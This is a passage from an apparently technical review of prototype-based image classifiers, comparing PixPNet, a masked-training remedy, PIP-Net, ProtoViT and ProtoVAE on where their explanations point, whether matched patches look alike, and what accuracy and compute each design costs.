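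2. It enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and keeps only the pixels in the top 10%. Everything else becomes zero.
3. The network processes this masked photograph and produces a second similarity map, s̄, for the same prototype.
4. The program adds a penalty to the training loss in proportion to the difference between the two maps, L = ‖s − s̄‖.

If the match depended only on the highlighted region, masking the rest of the image would not change the match score, and the penalty would be zero. Because the mask comes from the upsampled heatmap, the procedure trains the network to rely on the region the heatmap highlights. PRP instead leaves the network as it is and computes a heatmap meant to reflect what the network uses.

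The remedy's second component, masking augmentation, alters half of the training photographs. It selects one to six random rectangles in each photograph, each 10% to 50% of its width and height, and fills them with grey, fills them with random noise or adds noise to the existing pixels. A prototype that relies on scattered clues will often lose some of them, so training favours prototypes that depend on a small area.

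The table shows the networks' results on the misalignment benchmark before and after the remedy, using bird photographs and a ResNet-34 backbone. The last column gives accuracy after adversarial changes outside the highlighted rectangle.

| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy, original photographs (%) | Accuracy, altered photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
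| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 13.5 → 1.6 | 76.4 → 76.5 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.4 | 81.6 → 82.6 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 80.8 → 81.2 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 | 82.5 → 82.9 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

This is a large improvement for ProtoPNet, with no loss of accuracy. The fall in rank change matters most, because a network could also reduce its activation change by producing weaker matches, where the similarity formula is less steep. ProtoPool barely improved, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that its similarity function is the reason.

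The figures are somewhat favourable because Sacha and colleagues trained nine variants of the remedy for each network and present the one that did best on the test photographs. Among the variants trained on birds, masking augmentation alone cut ProtoPNet's rank change to 1.8 and its activation change to 5.0%, and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. The penalty alone, at its strongest setting, left a rank change of 4.8 and lowered accuracy to about 73%. On photographs of cars, however, augmentation alone left the activation change almost unchanged, at 28.3% compared with 28.4% before. Augmentation and the penalty together reduced it to 1.3% and raised accuracy on altered photographs from 78.1% to 86.4%.

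Augmentation adds almost nothing to the training time, while the second pass lengthens it by about 40%. Too strong a penalty can also lower a network's accuracy. ProtoTree's fell by about ten points at the setting that worked best for ProtoPNet.

Unlike PixPNet, this remedy gives no guarantee. Every pixel can still influence every latent patch, and the benchmark shows only that one kind of attack, which can change each pixel by a limited amount, now does much less damage. But the attack is harsher than the grey rectangles and masks used in training, so the network has learned to tolerate more than those alterations. Neither component rewards visual likeness.

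### Teaching patches to share a prototype

PIP-Net, the model trained on pairs of altered pictures, is the best-tested attempt to make prototypes match patches that really look alike. Nauta and colleagues used each channel of the latent grid as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. A softmax makes the channel values at each grid position add up to 1, so that ideally each patch belongs to one prototype. A prototype's score is its channel's highest value anywhere in the grid.

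For the two altered views of a picture, the alignment loss is

L = −average of log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the channel values of the same patch in the two views, and the average runs over all grid positions. With two prototypes, suppose that a patch has the values (0.9, 0.1) in both views. The product is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the second view gives (0.1, 0.9) instead, the loss rises to 1.71. If both views give (0.5, 0.5), they agree perfectly but the loss is still 0.69, so training also favours assigning each patch clearly to one prototype.

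A network could bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every picture to the same prototype. To prevent this, a second loss adds up each prototype's scores over a batch of pictures, applies tanh and takes the negative logarithm. The penalty is 4.6 for a prototype whose scores add up to 0.01, 0.27 for a total of 1, and practically zero for a total of 20. The second loss therefore prevents any prototype from disappearing altogether, but doesn't limit how often prototypes for common things such as sky can appear.

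After this stage, the network learns to classify images through a linear layer whose weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. Most weights end up at zero. If an image contains none of the relevant prototypes, every class scores near zero and the network can leave the image unclassified.

The alignment loss compares a patch only with an altered copy of itself, whereas an explanation compares parts of two different photographs. The loss trains the network to disregard the alterations that the designers chose, such as a change of colour, but it does not reward the network for matching the heads of two different woodpeckers. That ability has to come from the backbone and the class labels, which fits the earlier finding that prototype purity depended heavily on the backbone and rose once training included the labels.

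PIP-Net's design largely assumes the location claim, because it relies on the principle that a convolutional network's grid preserves spatial information. It also omits prototype projection, so a user has to infer what a prototype represents from the patches that activate it most. These patches can show a mixture of concepts, a problem that *Personalized Interpretability* tries to solve by splitting prototypes.

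The redesign requires a moderate amount of extra computation. Each picture goes through the network twice, once for each view. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) reports batches of 128 pictures in the first stage and 64 in the second, chosen so that the network fits on one graphics card.

### An independent test of PIP-Net

Schlinge and colleagues retrained PIP-Net, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid. They used photographs of birds and cars, as well as NICO, a collection of animal photographs that they split so that the test backgrounds differed from the training backgrounds. They counted a prototype as active in a photograph if its score was more than a tenth of the highest score.

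| Network | Accuracy, birds (%) | Accuracy, cars (%) | Accuracy, NICO animals (%) | Active prototypes per bird photograph | Active prototypes per animal photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 82.6 | 90.0 | 1,348 | 15.6 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 83.3 | 89.9 | 168 | 3.4 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 85.8 | 91.4 | 68 | 70.8 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all three, although it scored about 8% below its original results. Schlinge and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the coarser grid. So visual likeness need not reduce accuracy, but this comparison doesn't show how much of PIP-Net's lead comes from the alignment loss rather than its other differences.

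The counts of active prototypes exaggerate PIP-Net's advantage on birds. ProtoPNet's formula gives even a poor match, with a squared distance of 1, a similarity of 0.69. If the highest score in a photograph is 6.499, 0.69 is just over a tenth of it, so the prototype would count as active. PIP-Net's softmax, by contrast, pushes most values close to zero. PIP-Net's count also stays near 70 whatever the task, and the other two networks used far fewer prototypes for the ten kinds of animal in NICO.

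PRP maps also captured PIP-Net's matches better than those of the other two networks. Schlinge and colleagues concluded that such maps work better when a network keeps different features in separate channels. PIP-Net's prototypes peaked in different places within a photograph, whereas ProtoPNet's tended to cluster. PIP-Net's softmax almost ensures this separation, because two prototypes can't both have values near 1 at the same position.

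These changes did not make the prototypes reliably meaningful. PIP-Net had the same mismatches between test and training photographs described earlier, and its prototypes often marked the background on NICO and another collection of animal photographs. Two patches of grass do look alike, so "this looks like that" can be true even when the network relies on the background rather than the animal.

### A transformer backbone

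ProtoViT, which Ma, Donnelly and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the convolutional backbone with a vision transformer. Each prototype consists of up to four vectors instead of one, so a match can combine several patches of the photograph. In tests by Baniecki and Biecek, ProtoViT classified birds much more accurately than the original ProtoPNet, though the training conditions differed.

The best version stayed almost as accurate with prototypes taken from cars, so the better accuracy doesn't show that the matches are more trustworthy. Using a transformer doesn't settle the location claim by itself, because attention can pass information between any two of the patches it starts with. By the last layer, each vector can depend on the whole photograph. Checking this with PRP would require the adaptations for attention discussed earlier.

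### Prototypes of whole images

ProtoVAE (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022), whose first author also led the work on PRP, represents the whole picture by a single vector and compares that vector with its prototypes, instead of comparing parts. It builds on a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns a picture into a probability distribution over vectors and a decoder network turns vectors back into pictures.

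This design avoids several of ProtoPNet's problems because it has no grid whose positions might not line up with the photograph, no similarity map to enlarge and no rectangle to put in the wrong place. A decoder can also turn a prototype directly into a picture, so people can view the prototype even if it doesn't equal a patch of a training photograph.

Whole-image prototypes give the user less information in return. If two pictures of birds match, the user doesn't learn whether the beak, the pose or the sky brought their vectors close together. Finding out takes a further method, such as relevance propagation, which Gautam's *prp.py* script, discussed earlier, applies to ProtoVAE. The picture of a prototype also depends on the decoder, which may add details that the classifier ignores or blur details that it uses. Decoding was already a weak point of Li and colleagues' 2017 model. The likeness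 claim for ProtoVAE therefore needs separate tests of whether the decoded picture shows what the vector contains and whether vectors close together come from pictures that people find similar.

### The designs against the three claims

PixPNet and the training remedy of Sacha and colleagues address location in different ways. One could combine either with PIP-Net's alignment loss, because the methods change different parts of the training or the backbone. The table lists what each design offers on its own.

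| Design | Location | Likeness | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixPNet | Guaranteed up to the border of the receptive field, with no ranking of pixels inside it | Not addressed | Each class total is the sum of ten scores | 5 to 7 points of accuracy for small fields with VGG-13 or VGG-16, relative to its best version |
| Masked second pass with masking augmentation | Much better on the benchmark, except for ProtoPool, but not guaranteed | Not addressed | Unchanged | About 40% more training time |
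| PIP-Net | Assumed from the grid, though PRP maps fit it better than ProtoPNet or ProtoPool | Trained on two views of the same patch; purer prototypes, but some still mix concepts | Prototypes can only add evidence; about 70 are active per photograph | No link to one particular training patch; two views of every picture in training |
| ProtoViT | Not guaranteed, because attention mixes patches | Accuracy is no evidence for it, as the car prototypes showed | Depends on what the similarities measure | Relevance maps are harder to compute |
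| ProtoVAE | Makes no claim about matching parts | Depends on the decoder as well as on the vectors | Depends on what the whole-image similarities measure | Cannot point to a matching part |
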